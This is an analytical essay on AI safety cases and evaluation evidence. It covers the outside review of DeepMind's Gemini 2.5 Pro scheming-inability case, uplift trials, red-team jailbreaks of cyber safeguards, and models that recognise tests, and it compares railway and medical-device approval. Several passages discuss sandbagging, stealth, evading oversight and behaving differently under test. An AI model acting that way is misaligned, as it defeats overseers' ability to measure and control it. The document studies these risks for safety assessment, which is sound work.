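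Another weak point is that the evidence that the model lacks stealth may not be independent of the evidence that it lacks awareness. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the outside review, objects that both claims rely on the same method of testing. If a model did badly on purpose, for example, both sets of results would be misleading. In the worst case, the model would have the necessary awareness whenever it had the necessary stealth. The probability that it lacks at least one of these abilities would then fall from 0.98 to 0.9, and support for the conclusion would fall to 0.72.

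Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues recommend that DeepMind argue the model lacks both abilities, because either one might be enough to cause harm. Suppose the reviewer gives an 80% chance that harm requires both abilities, 15% that either one is enough, and 5% that harm requires neither. If either is enough, the model is safe only if it lacks both, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Total support becomes 0.784 + 0.15 × 0.72, or about 0.89. The same test results now give some protection against an error in the first premise.

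These figures are not estimates for Gemini. The reviewers declined to put numbers on the evidence because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped.

### What the outside reviewers did

Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. They had backgrounds in safety engineering, machine learning and AI governance, though some had never worked on a safety case. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had developed with John Rushby. Under this method, a case is complete only when no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion. Reviewers check that each step is valid and that the evidence supports it, then deliberately search for defeaters, and finally assess the remaining risk.

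Each reviewer first read the case alone, so they wouldn't all fix on the same problems. Two of them then each took one branch of the argument and criticised each other's work. The team also built its own model of the deployed system, listed ways harm could occur, and wrote three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that the original had not established its conclusion. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, in order to offset the authors' natural tendency to look for confirmation.

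The reviewers had difficulty with the top-level claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", because DeepMind had not defined severe harm in the paper. In another publication, DeepMind had described it as "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact level for society to decide. The reviewers replied that, without a consensus in society, the developer has to define the term. They defined it themselves as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

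The scope was unclear too. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain software that billions of people rely on. DeepMind also didn't specify whether "the model" included the tools, memory and other software around it. The reviewers modeled the deployed system as eleven components and said DeepMind had tested only one, the language model itself. The paper's text discussed harm through scheming, but its top-level claim wasn't limited to scheming, so it seemed to cover accidents as well.

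### Two accidents as counterexamples

DeepMind supported the stealth half of its first premise by claiming that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers looked for counterexamples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary controls let a harmful change through without anyone using stealth.

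CrowdStrike is the better counterexample. Knight Capital lost less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers had set as their minimum for severe harm, so by their definition its loss doesn't contradict the claim.

Both were also accidents, whereas DeepMind's argument was about a model that deliberately hides what it is doing. DeepMind could reply that it never meant to rule out accidents. That reply would preserve the narrower conclusion about scheming, but DeepMind would have to give up the top-level claim as written. It would also leave a gap in the reasoning about stealth. DeepMind inferred from the supposed success of ordinary oversight that a model would need exceptional stealth, but the CrowdStrike outage shows that ordinary oversight can miss a very costly error. The outage doesn't show how often that happens, or whether DeepMind's controls are better than CrowdStrike's were.

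DeepMind had labelled its support for the claim about oversight "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing oversight of AI systems to oversight of employees. Even if oversight of employees works well, the analogy holds only if the company watches its AI systems at least as closely and the systems resemble people in the ways that matter. DeepMind itself had raised doubts about both.

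### The evidence, the defeaters and the reply

The evidence for the second premise was better, but weaker than the number of tests suggests. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness checked essentially the same thing, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. The reviewers concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use.

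The review lists twenty defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already noted in its own paper, including that AI systems can act faster than human overseers and that its comparisons with human performance used very few people. DeepMind and the reviewers disagreed over what to do about such doubts. DeepMind called its defeaters important but expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why that risk was acceptable.

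DeepMind's part in the review was small. Mary Phuong, the first author of the safety case, clarified the intended top-level claim before the project began. The reviewers understood the claim to be deliberately broad, on DeepMind's assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. DeepMind could also comment on a draft near the end of the project. Barrett and colleagues report no comments, and DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply.

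The reviewers may have held DeepMind's safety case to too strict a standard. They judged it as the basis for a real deployment decision, but they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it that way or had published it as exploratory research, which can reasonably leave out a full analysis of hazards. However, DeepMind cited the case in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the document that describes the model to the public, so readers had some reason to rely on it.

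The reviewers set out to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unsafe. They showed that DeepMind's document, as it stood, could not justify a high-stakes decision, but they did not establish that the model was dangerous. They could criticize the argument in such detail only because DeepMind had published it, and they worried that criticism might discourage other companies from publishing theirs.

### Using the case somewhere else

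In the follow-up, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried to use DeepMind's case as a customer might. They imagined that a company whose robots work alongside people wanted a Gemini 2.5 agent to write its product code. The company wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million, a hundredth of the $1 billion that the earlier review had treated as severe harm. It would also use the model without Google's internal oversight, which DeepMind's argument depended on.

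For that reason, the follow-up suggests that DeepMind's inability argument was arguably a control argument. Under Clymer and colleagues' definition, an inability argument must hold even when nobody restricts the system, but DeepMind had to assume that overseers were watching, since a model would otherwise have no need for stealth. If it is a control argument, a reviewer should also ask for evidence that the controls work, because most of DeepMind's evidence was about the model.

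The team could not make a case for the imagined company's original plan, so it limited the model to one group of developers, added new controls and replaced the decision to deploy with one to invest in more safety work. The team acknowledged that its draft used a target of 1 in 10,000 without deriving it and kept parts of DeepMind's argument that the team considered flawed. Evidently, even experienced critics of safety cases find them hard to write. The team also doubts that genuine inability arguments will remain possible for the most capable systems, which fits the progression that Clymer and colleagues predicted.

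### Starting too late

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue more generally in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case from industries such as aviation and nuclear power but left out much of the method. Engineers in those industries start the case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. They identify hazards (potential sources of harm) and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. They remove the hazards they can, reduce the others, and record who accepted the remaining risk. AI researchers, by contrast, mostly start the case with a finished model and argue that tests found nothing wrong with it.

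Feakins and colleagues compare a safety case for AI to one for aircraft engines. An engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and a bird-strike test is only one step in the argument. For an AI model, they sketch a case that would cover decisions from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. A developer that can't remove all information about weapons from its training data would record that, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add further safeguards, and state the remaining risk. It would also record the side effects it had accepted, such as a model that flatters its users more.

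The criticism fits the Gemini case well. DeepMind described three threats: sabotage of code, research and decisions. But the reviewers found no systematic record of hazards and no argument that the list of threats was complete. An engineer who started by listing hazards would probably have written down "a faulty change to widely used software" early on, and DeepMind could then have dealt with the CrowdStrike problem or explicitly excluded it before publication.

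The comparison with engines is imperfect, though, because engineers largely choose an engine's properties, while developers discover much of what a model can do by testing it after training. A safety case for a model therefore has to rely more on tests. Inability arguments are also less exposed to this criticism than the other types. If a model cannot do something dangerous, it doesn't matter much how carefully the company built it. The history matters far more when a developer argues that a capable model is trustworthy, because training may have rewarded the model for deceiving people in ways that the tests missed. The criticism from Feakins and colleagues thus applies more strongly to the safety cases that developers will need next than to the one DeepMind wrote.

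The outside reviewers' third counter-case supports them on different grounds. Developers update their models often, and a test of one version is weak evidence about the next unless the company controls and checks its changes. The reviewers also wanted evidence, which no model test can supply, that someone in the organisation could stop a release despite commercial pressure.

### Arguing for a conclusion

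Safety cases may also bias the people who write them. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* recommends that companies publish risk reports instead, on the grounds that safety cases have "bad epistemic effects" because they require researchers to argue that a model is safe. Researchers in that position may give favourable evidence too much weight without writing anything false. A reader of the post replied that the document's name would make little difference, since writers who avoid discussing extreme dangers in a safety case would probably avoid them in a risk report too.

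The Gemini case is some evidence about both positions, though neither side offers an experiment. DeepMind's researchers wrote down half of the defeaters that a hostile team later listed, so the format didn't stop them from seeing problems. But they kept the conclusion "could not", even though they wrote "almost certainly incapable" in the paper's abstract. The pressure to reach a conclusion seems to have affected how they weighed the doubts more than whether they noticed them. A risk report would relieve some of that pressure, because its writers could state a level of risk without showing that it was low enough. But if the company has to defend its decision to release the model, somebody there will still have to argue that the risk is acceptable.

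Clymer and colleagues propose that reviewers read a "risk case" alongside the safety case, like the prosecution and defence in a trial. Feakins and colleagues object that industry authorities, including Britain's Ministry of Defence, have considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. That is a reason for caution, but the three counter-cases in the Gemini review served a similar purpose and produced useful objections. Adversarial reviewers will have biases too, as the inclusion of Knight Capital suggests, so someone has to check their arguments as well.

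Time may be the bigger obstacle. DeepMind meant its case to cover Gemini 2.5 Pro and its immediate successors for about four months. The outside review took three months and appeared eleven months after the case did, too late to affect any decision the case covered. The reviewers say they found many of the main problems on a first reading. If they had worked closely with DeepMind, they could have sent the case back at once and asked for the missing definitions.

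Writing a safety case used to require people to understand the system, a benefit that haste and automation also threaten. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn that AI tools can now produce a coherent safety case that nobody at the company really understands. They propose that the person who approves a deployment should have to explain the case, predict how the system would behave in new circumstances, and say which parts they do not understand. They have designed tests for this but have not yet tried them on anyone.

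## What tests, trials and expert judgement can show

The outside reviewers accepted that Gemini 2.5 Pro had done badly on DeepMind's tests, but they doubted that this showed it lacked the abilities that matter in real use. Other kinds of safety evidence leave a similar gap, because a developer measures something observable, such as a test score, and needs at least one further assumption to draw a conclusion about harm in the world.

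### Failing to find a capability

Testers who don't find a dangerous capability have ruled it out only if their test would very probably have found it. In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tried Claude Mythos 5 on "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, and the model did not complete it. Taken alone, this might suggest that models of this strength cannot attack such systems. But an earlier model, Mythos Preview, did about equally well on the institute's cyber tests overall and had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute drew no strong conclusion from the failure, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. (These are the same model. Fable 5 is the public version with extra safeguards, and Mythos 5 goes only to vetted partners.)

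A model can also score below a threshold because of how testers mark its answers. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 on a long virology task as notable. Mythos Preview scored 0.81, but the newer Mythos 5 scored 0.77 because its shorter answers skipped small steps that the marking scheme rewards. Anthropic did not conclude from the lower score that Mythos 5 was less dangerous, as a company applying the cut-off mechanically would have done.

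When testers fail to find an ability in a model, the result is more convincing if they tried as hard as a real attacker would and showed that the test detects the ability in a model known to have it.

### Automated tests

An automated test measures how many set tasks a model can complete without human help. A low score can rule out a danger if the tasks cover something an attacker would need. For example, a model that can't answer routine questions about failed experiments probably can't guide a novice through a laboratory procedure. A high score is harder to interpret because the novice would still have to carry out the procedure.

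AI models now rarely score low on biology tests. An organiser of a large uplift trial, writing for METR (2026), notes that until recently companies could point to models doing worse than experts. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

A test also stops distinguishing between models once they score near the maximum, which is why Anthropic no longer runs the cyber benchmark Cybench. Even before then, a test can hide large differences. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known software flaws, Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%. When Anthropic asked them to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. A reviewer who saw only the CyberGym scores would think the two models were about equally dangerous.

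A near-maximum score causes a different problem when the developer has tied it to a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions of the same models, published in September, describes a test of how well a model can run online influence campaigns. A version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual refusals scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both are good reasons to distrust a high score, but Anthropic could have known about the simulated targets when it chose the range, so a reviewer should ask what score, if any, would have counted as crossing the threshold. OpenAI treats a model as over a threshold when it cannot rule that out, so under its rule an inconclusive result would normally lead to stronger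 safeguards.

The UK institute tested Mythos 5's cyber abilities on small simulated networks with no defenders to respond to an attack, and testers gave the model a starting point and an objective. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos 5 can attack small, weakly secured business networks once it is inside them.

### Comparing generalists with specialists

Anthropic's second biological threshold concerns whether a model can replace scarce specialists, so the company compares specialists with non-specialists. In the June exercise, six teams had 16 hours to design a way of protecting crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Each team paired someone skilled at using language models with a biologist who had a doctorate. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams.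 In September, with the newer model and five teams, the specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart.

If the generalists had stayed far behind, Anthropic could have argued that the model does not replace a specialist on this kind of task. Neither exercise supports that argument or shows that the model does replace one. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two of six places by chance one time in five. Every team also had the model, so the rankings don't show how far behind the generalists would have been without it. Applying either result to weapons also requires assuming that protecting a crop on paper takes the same scarce skills as designing a pathogen and making it work.

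Anthropic called the June exercise its strongest single sign that Mythos 5 might have crossed the threshold. It decided that the model had not, mainly because the model rarely produced new ideas and would carry out plans even after detecting flaws in them. Anthropic also gave less weight to impressive test results in general because, in its experience, models do worse in real work than on well-defined tasks. That is plausible, but a developer can discount any alarming result this way. A reviewer should ask how much the developer discounts such results and what evidence would be strong enough to overcome that.

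### A trial with 153 novices

In a randomised uplift trial, researchers choose at random which participants get the model. This prevents the more able or determined participants from choosing the model and making it look more useful than it is.

The research group Active Site ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They gave 77 participants the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. The main measure was how many people completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed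 the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people with models (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The model users got further, though, with a higher share completing 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues later pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that models multiplied the chance of completing the three main tasks by 1.32. The 95% range ran from 0.69, which would mean that models lowered the chance, to 2.35.

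The headline result was reassuring, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the internet group's actual rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If a reviewer starts out thinking it equally likely that the models double those odds or make no difference, learning only that such a trial found no significant effect should lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. The actual counts, which slightly favoured the internet group, lower it to roughly 30%. With the planned 90% chance of detecting a doubling, a null result alone would have lowered the probability to about 10%.

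The trial is most relevant to thresholds for helping novices, such as Anthropic's first biological threshold and OpenAI's High. Neither company puts a number on the help it will accept, so we compare the trial with the limits from the earlier worked example. With 5 attempted attacks a year, the largest acceptable uplift was 3, and the trial's whole range is below that. With 50 attempts, the limit was 1.2, and the trial's central estimate is above that. Whether the trial could justify releasing these models without safeguards therefore depends on how many attacks people attempt each year.

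This comparison also assumes that uplift in three laboratory tasks equals uplift in a whole attack. Hong and colleagues warn against that kind of extrapolation. Their participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. The researchers also say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, since users will become more skilled and developers will build better tools around the models. During the trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image to ask what had gone wrong.

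Models helped novices much more in tests on a screen than in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with models outperformed people with only the internet, and even experts, on biology tasks relevant to weapons. Ten of the novices had no science background and did mostly written tasks, while 47 had a science background and did programming tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices in a laboratory often can't recognise a wrong answer or don't know what to ask next, and that manual skills are hard to learn from text. Both groups in their trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A developer that relies on screen-based results may therefore overestimate the danger from novices, though probably less so for attacks that happen entirely on a computer.

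A good trial also takes longer than companies usually wait before releasing a model. This trial cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it ran. A METR author proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the cheaper tests that companies use on each model. This works only if the company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, so it doesn't work for models with downloadable weights.

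Trials for a particular release tend to be tiny. For Mythos 5, Anthropic gave seven chemists with doctorates access to the model and three others access only to the internet. This trial tested the model being released and addressed the threshold directly, but one unusually good chemist among the three could have changed the result.

The Active Site trial makes a very large effect unlikely for models of the 2025 generation, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one, and models have improved since. It therefore doesn't show that developers were wrong to add safeguards that year.

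### Attacks on the safeguards

In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, skilled testers try to get around a model's safeguards and measure how much effort it takes to obtain forbidden help. A successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail, but an unsuccessful one shows only that these testers did not find a way in the time they had. A developer who cites unsuccessful attacks as evidence that the safeguards will hold must therefore assume that real attackers are no more skilled or patient than the testers.

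Before Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested the model's cyber safeguards with manual and automated attacks and probing by security experts. The safeguards screen the model's internal activity for signs of a dangerous request, then pass suspicious conversations to a second model that helps decide whether to block them. The institute's published statement does not include the number of testers or attempts.

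Within a few hours the testers had a jailbreak, a way past the safeguards, that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days they could sometimes make it carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long one. They were still working on this when Anthropic released the model. The institute called the results interim and warned that the time taken did not measure how Fable 5's safeguards compare with others.

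Anthropic had placed the model in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers and added these safeguards as a precaution. The results were meant to help show that Fable 5 was safe enough for general release. The closest thing to a pass mark was Anthropic's expectation that the safeguards would withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The safeguards prevented complete, automated attacks for the period reported, but they let through at least one useful answer about exploiting software on the first day, so whether they met that expectation depends on which of these they were supposed to prevent. Anthropic's summary, that breaking the safeguards is extremely difficult though not impossible, fits much better if the aim was to prevent complete attacks. A developer could avoid this ambiguity by writing down in advance which kind of safeguard failure would block a release.

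Anthropic chose tasks for other outside testers that its older models could usually complete, so when an attack failed, the likely reason was the safeguard rather than the model's lack of ability.

A high blocking rate in ordinary tests is weaker evidence. On a benchmark of attacks on a component of the Chrome browser, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average, but nobody in that test was trying to hide what they were doing. Results also may not carry over between models. A public contest had drawn about 100,000 attempts by early June, but participants were attacking similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, so the developer has to assume that Fable 5's safeguards would hold up equally well.

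### What experts believe

Developers ask experts to judge what tests can't measure, such as whether an attack plan would work. Experts can rule out a particular plan by identifying a step that would fail, but their overall impression of danger is harder to check.

The Active Site trial is a rare case where predictions can be compared with an outcome. Subject-matter experts and people with a strong forecasting record predicted, on average, that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the main tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The forecasters overestimated both how well novices would do and how much models would help them. One trial doesn't show that experts always exaggerate the danger.

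Forecasters also have to estimate how laboratory results translate into harm, because nobody can test this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely, so they expected risk to rise by less than the laboratory uplift. Their forecasts moved closer together after they saw the trial results and one another's answers. Agreement reached this way makes a risk estimate look more reliable, but the forecasters could all be wrong in the same direction.

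Experts who have used the same model can rate it very differently. In Anthropic's September exercise, experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0, nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches, to 4, the insight of a world-leading expert. Two chemists gave it a 3, the level of a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0, a disagreement that an average would conceal. The third chemist may have been harder to impress or worse at using the model, and a reviewer would need the transcripts to find out. The experts also rated the feasibility of scenarios they had developed themselves, and ratings from other people would have been better evidence. Staff surveys, like the one METR criticised in February, also depend on impressions.

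### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test might hide dangerous abilities or behave better than usual. It might also behave worse, because a simulation has no real consequences. Test results can therefore understate or overstate the risk.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models to judge how test-like 746 transcripts were, 413 of them from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. The real conversations came from public sources, which probably differ from any one company's traffic.

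The researchers asked the models directly, so they measured whether models can recognise a test, not whether they do so unprompted or act on it. The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would, and another in which researchers had trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless the developer specifies which kind of awareness it measured.

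*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned. The model said so often that it was being tested that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. Declining was sensible, but a developer under time pressure may be tempted to take the lack of a verdict to mean that there is no problem.

A model that recognises a test may act differently during it, which most weakens the parts of a safety case about how the model chooses to behave. This should matter less for claims about filters, since these are partly separate from the model. In the Active Site trial, the models answered real people's questions about real experiments, so they probably had less reason to suspect a test. Li and colleagues recommend that developers report how recognisable each test is alongside its results. Researchers can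 also examine or alter a model's internal activity to see whether awareness of a test changes its behaviour, but most outsiders don't have the access to do this with a commercial model.

### The standards in the European code

Appendix 3 of the EU code of practice sets standards for the tests that a developer must complete before putting a model on the market. An outsider with only the published report can check some of them, at least in part:

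| Standard | What an outsider can check | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity: the result is accurate within the test | Sample size, error ranges and blinding, if reported | Whether test answers were in the training data |
| External validity: the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test | Whether the developer explains how the test differs from real use | Whether the model behaves the same way in real use |
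| Reproducibility: others can get the same result | Public tests, run on the public model | Private tests, and any run without safeguards |
| Drawing out full ability: testers match the skill of likely attackers and the tools of likely users | The tools, attempts and computing budget, if reported | What a more determined tester would have found |
| Safeguards: tests cover deliberate attacks, in as much depth as the decision requires | The kinds of attack and how often they worked, if reported | Details that would help attackers |
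| Qualified testers with enough time, information and access | The testers' names and the length of testing, if reported | The quality of the access and support they had |
| Independent outside testing, with limited exceptions | Who did the testing | Contract terms that could limit independence |

The phrase "if reported" matters because Measure 10.2 of the European Commission's text requires a developer to publish a summary of its report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and the developer may remove sensitive details. The EU's AI Office can request a detailed account of the tests, so it could check much more of the table than an academic could.

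Because Hong and colleagues published their trial in full, a reader can see how they assigned and blinded the groups, recalculate the main comparison, and read their own statement that the trial was too small. The published account of the attacks on Fable 5's safeguards contains much less detail, but it gives the approximate time spent. The interim results came from two or three days of work, whereas the code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests.

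Outsiders can also compare one report with the next. Anthropic tests whether a model can design DNA fragments that form a dangerous virus but get past DNA suppliers' screening. In June it defined "high concern" as evading all screening methods for at least one of ten pathogens. In September it changed the definition to meeting every criterion, on every method, for all ten. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for one pathogen, which is much further from the September definition than from the June one. Anthropic plans to drop the test because it doubts that the scores indicate whether the designs would work, so the change may have little practical effect. But someone who read only the September report would not know that the threshold had been lower in June.

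## How other industries approve a system because it resembles an accepted one

Direct tests of a new system can take months and still be inconclusive, as happened in the Active Site laboratory trial of 153 people. Railway, medical and aviation regulators often accept a less demanding argument, in which a company shows that its new system closely resembles one already in use. Some of these approvals went badly enough that investigators traced what had gone wrong.

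### Three ways to accept a risk on European railways

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) governs how railway companies assess significant changes to equipment, operations or organisation. For each hazard, a company can show that the risk is acceptable in one of three ways:

1. It can follow a code of practice, meaning written rules that the industry widely recognises as controlling that hazard.
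2. It can compare the new system with a reference system, which is a similar system that has already proved acceptably safe in use.
3. It can estimate the risk explicitly and compare the estimate with a set criterion, such as the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion operating hours.

The company chooses the method, and the independent assessor may not impose a different one. The company can also combine methods. For example, it might build a train's brakes to a recognised code, justify the doors by comparison with an older train, and estimate the risk of new control software from scratch.

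An explicit estimate has to be stable, meaning that minor changes in its assumptions must not significantly change the safety requirements. The earlier worked example on biological weapons would fail this test badly, because different plausible inputs moved the largest acceptable uplift from 21-fold to 2%. Comparing a new system with an older one avoids that calculation, but only if somebody has already established that the older system is safe.

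### The test for a reference system

Under point 2.4.2 of the regulation, a reference system must meet at least four conditions:

- It has already proved acceptably safe in use, and would still qualify for approval in the country where the company wants to make the change.
- Its functions and interfaces (its connections with other systems) are similar to those of the new system.
- It operates under similar conditions.
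- Its physical environment is similar.

The second half of the first condition excludes old equipment that still runs but that an authority would no longer approve. If a reference system meets all four conditions, the company may treat the risks from the hazards that system covers as acceptable. The company can then take its safety requirements from the reference system's safety analysis or accident record.

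Suppose an operator wants to fit trains on a mountain line with automatic doors that have worked safely for ten years on a lowland line. The doors do the same job and connect to the same controls, but the lowland line never had heavy ice. The operator has to show that the doors are at least as safe in ice as they were without it. It could use a second reference system, such as doors on another mountain line, a code of practice, or an explicit estimate. If it can't show this, it has to add safety measures for the ice, such as heated sensors, and justify them with a code of practice or an explicit estimate. It can still rely on the lowland record for any hazard that ice doesn't affect, so it needs new evidence only where the two systems differ, provided it has found all the differences.

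An independent assessment body checks how the company applied the method and whether the results are suitable. It studies the company's documents, examines how the company managed safety and quality during the change, and reports any breaches and the limits of its own work. The company usually appoints this body, which can be an internal team if it meets the criteria for competence and independence. The company can disagree with the assessor's conclusions but must justify this in writing.

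Once a system has passed, other assessors are not allowed to reassess it. This applies only if the new user will run the system under the same functional, operational and environmental conditions and apply equivalent criteria for acceptable risk. A company can therefore rely on the approval in another country, but not for a different use.

### Who decides that a change is small

The full procedure applies only to significant changes, and the company decides which changes are significant unless national rules do. It has to consider the worst credible outcome, how new and complex the change is, and whether it could monitor the change in service and undo it. It must also count recent safety-related changes that it judged insignificant. Otherwise, a company could split a large change into small ones and avoid assessing any of them.

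*Report on the Return of EXperience (REX)* (Jovicic, 2018), a review for the European Union Agency for Railways, found that railway companies judge fewer than 5% of changes significant. Most changes may well be routine, but the review also found that a shortage of qualified experts encourages companies to class safety-related changes as insignificant, and that only a small minority apply the method correctly. The agency saw no urgent need to revise the method, because it had worked for that minority. The evidence is thin, since only 38 of the 115 organisations consulted replied, and about half the national safety authorities sent nothing even though the law required them to help.

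### Substantial equivalence in American medicine

In the United States, most new medical devices reach the market under section 510(k) of the law on medical devices. The manufacturer notifies the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023) sets out the test. The two devices must have the same intended use, and either the same technological characteristics or differences that don't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. If the characteristics differ, the manufacturer must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

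Unlike a railway reference system, a predicate need not have proved safe in use. It may have reached the market because it was equivalent to an older device, and so on back to products on sale before 28 May 1976, when the current law took effect. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) found that nobody had systematically assessed those early devices individually for safety and effectiveness. A predicate can even be a device that its maker has recalled, as long as the FDA did not order it off the market and no court found it adulterated or misbranded.

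New technology rarely stops a device from qualifying as equivalent. About 15% of the moderate- and high-risk submissions that the FDA decided in 2005–2007 had new technological characteristics, and the agency found 99.5% of these equivalent. This suggests that "equivalent" covers a wide range of differences. It doesn't prove the FDA was too lenient, because the agency can ask for clinical studies before deciding and manufacturers may not submit their weakest cases.

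### How small differences add up

Suppose that 3% of implants of an original design fail within five years, and that a reviewer comparing two devices could miss an increase of a tenth in the failure rate. The next version could then fail at 3.3% without the reviewer noticing. If manufacturers compare each version only with the one before, the seventh successor could fail at 5.8%, almost double the original rate, even though no reviewer was off by more than a tenth. This is a worst case, because some changes make devices safer. A reviewer who compared the seventh successor directly with the original would be much more likely to notice the problem.

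*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. A typical mesh cited one predicate, but the meshes had a median of 33 ancestors, spread over about seven generations.

Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, examined the Da Vinci Si surgical robot and found 50 devices in its ancestry, in 15 of the FDA's product categories. One was a positioning system classed with operating tables, and another was a dissector classed with gauze. A manufacturer can therefore arrive at a very new kind of machine by combining features of familiar ones. The paper also cites earlier research on the ancestry of surgical robots, in which only 7.3% of clearances came with clinical data and 27.9% came with no supporting data at all. However, Lefkovich and Rothenberg think non-clinical testing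 controls the risk from small changes in most cases, and a long ancestry is not in itself evidence that a device is dangerous.

### The DePuy ASR hip

The ASR was an artificial hip in which a metal ball moved against a metal cup. DePuy Orthopaedics' *510(k) Summary* (2005) named three predicates: metal cup liners from another of its hips, a rival's metal-on-metal system, and a set of heads and adapter sleeves. The company claimed equivalence because the designs, materials and intended uses were similar, and the FDA cleared the device in August 2005. In July 2008 the agency cleared the ASR XL, which raised the maximum head size from 55 mm to 63 mm. According to a copy of the FDA's record published by Innolitics, DePuy provided no clinical data for the extension.

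*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the XL hip implant back through 95 devices and more than five decades. The chain ended at three metal hips from before 1976, according to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013). Manufacturers had long since discontinued all three because patients who had them needed repeat surgery far more often than patients with other hips. The XL's surface, metal-on-metal joint and large head each resembled a feature of some earlier device, but no earlier device had combined them.

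Lefkovich and Rothenberg write instead that clinical trials and safe use had supported the earlier devices. That is hard to reconcile with three discontinued ancestors, or with the Institute of Medicine's finding about devices from before 1976. Even if they are right, good results for separate features would not have shown how the features behaved together. The ASR failed because the ball and cup wore against each other and released metal particles, and that wear depends on how the two parts fit and move together.

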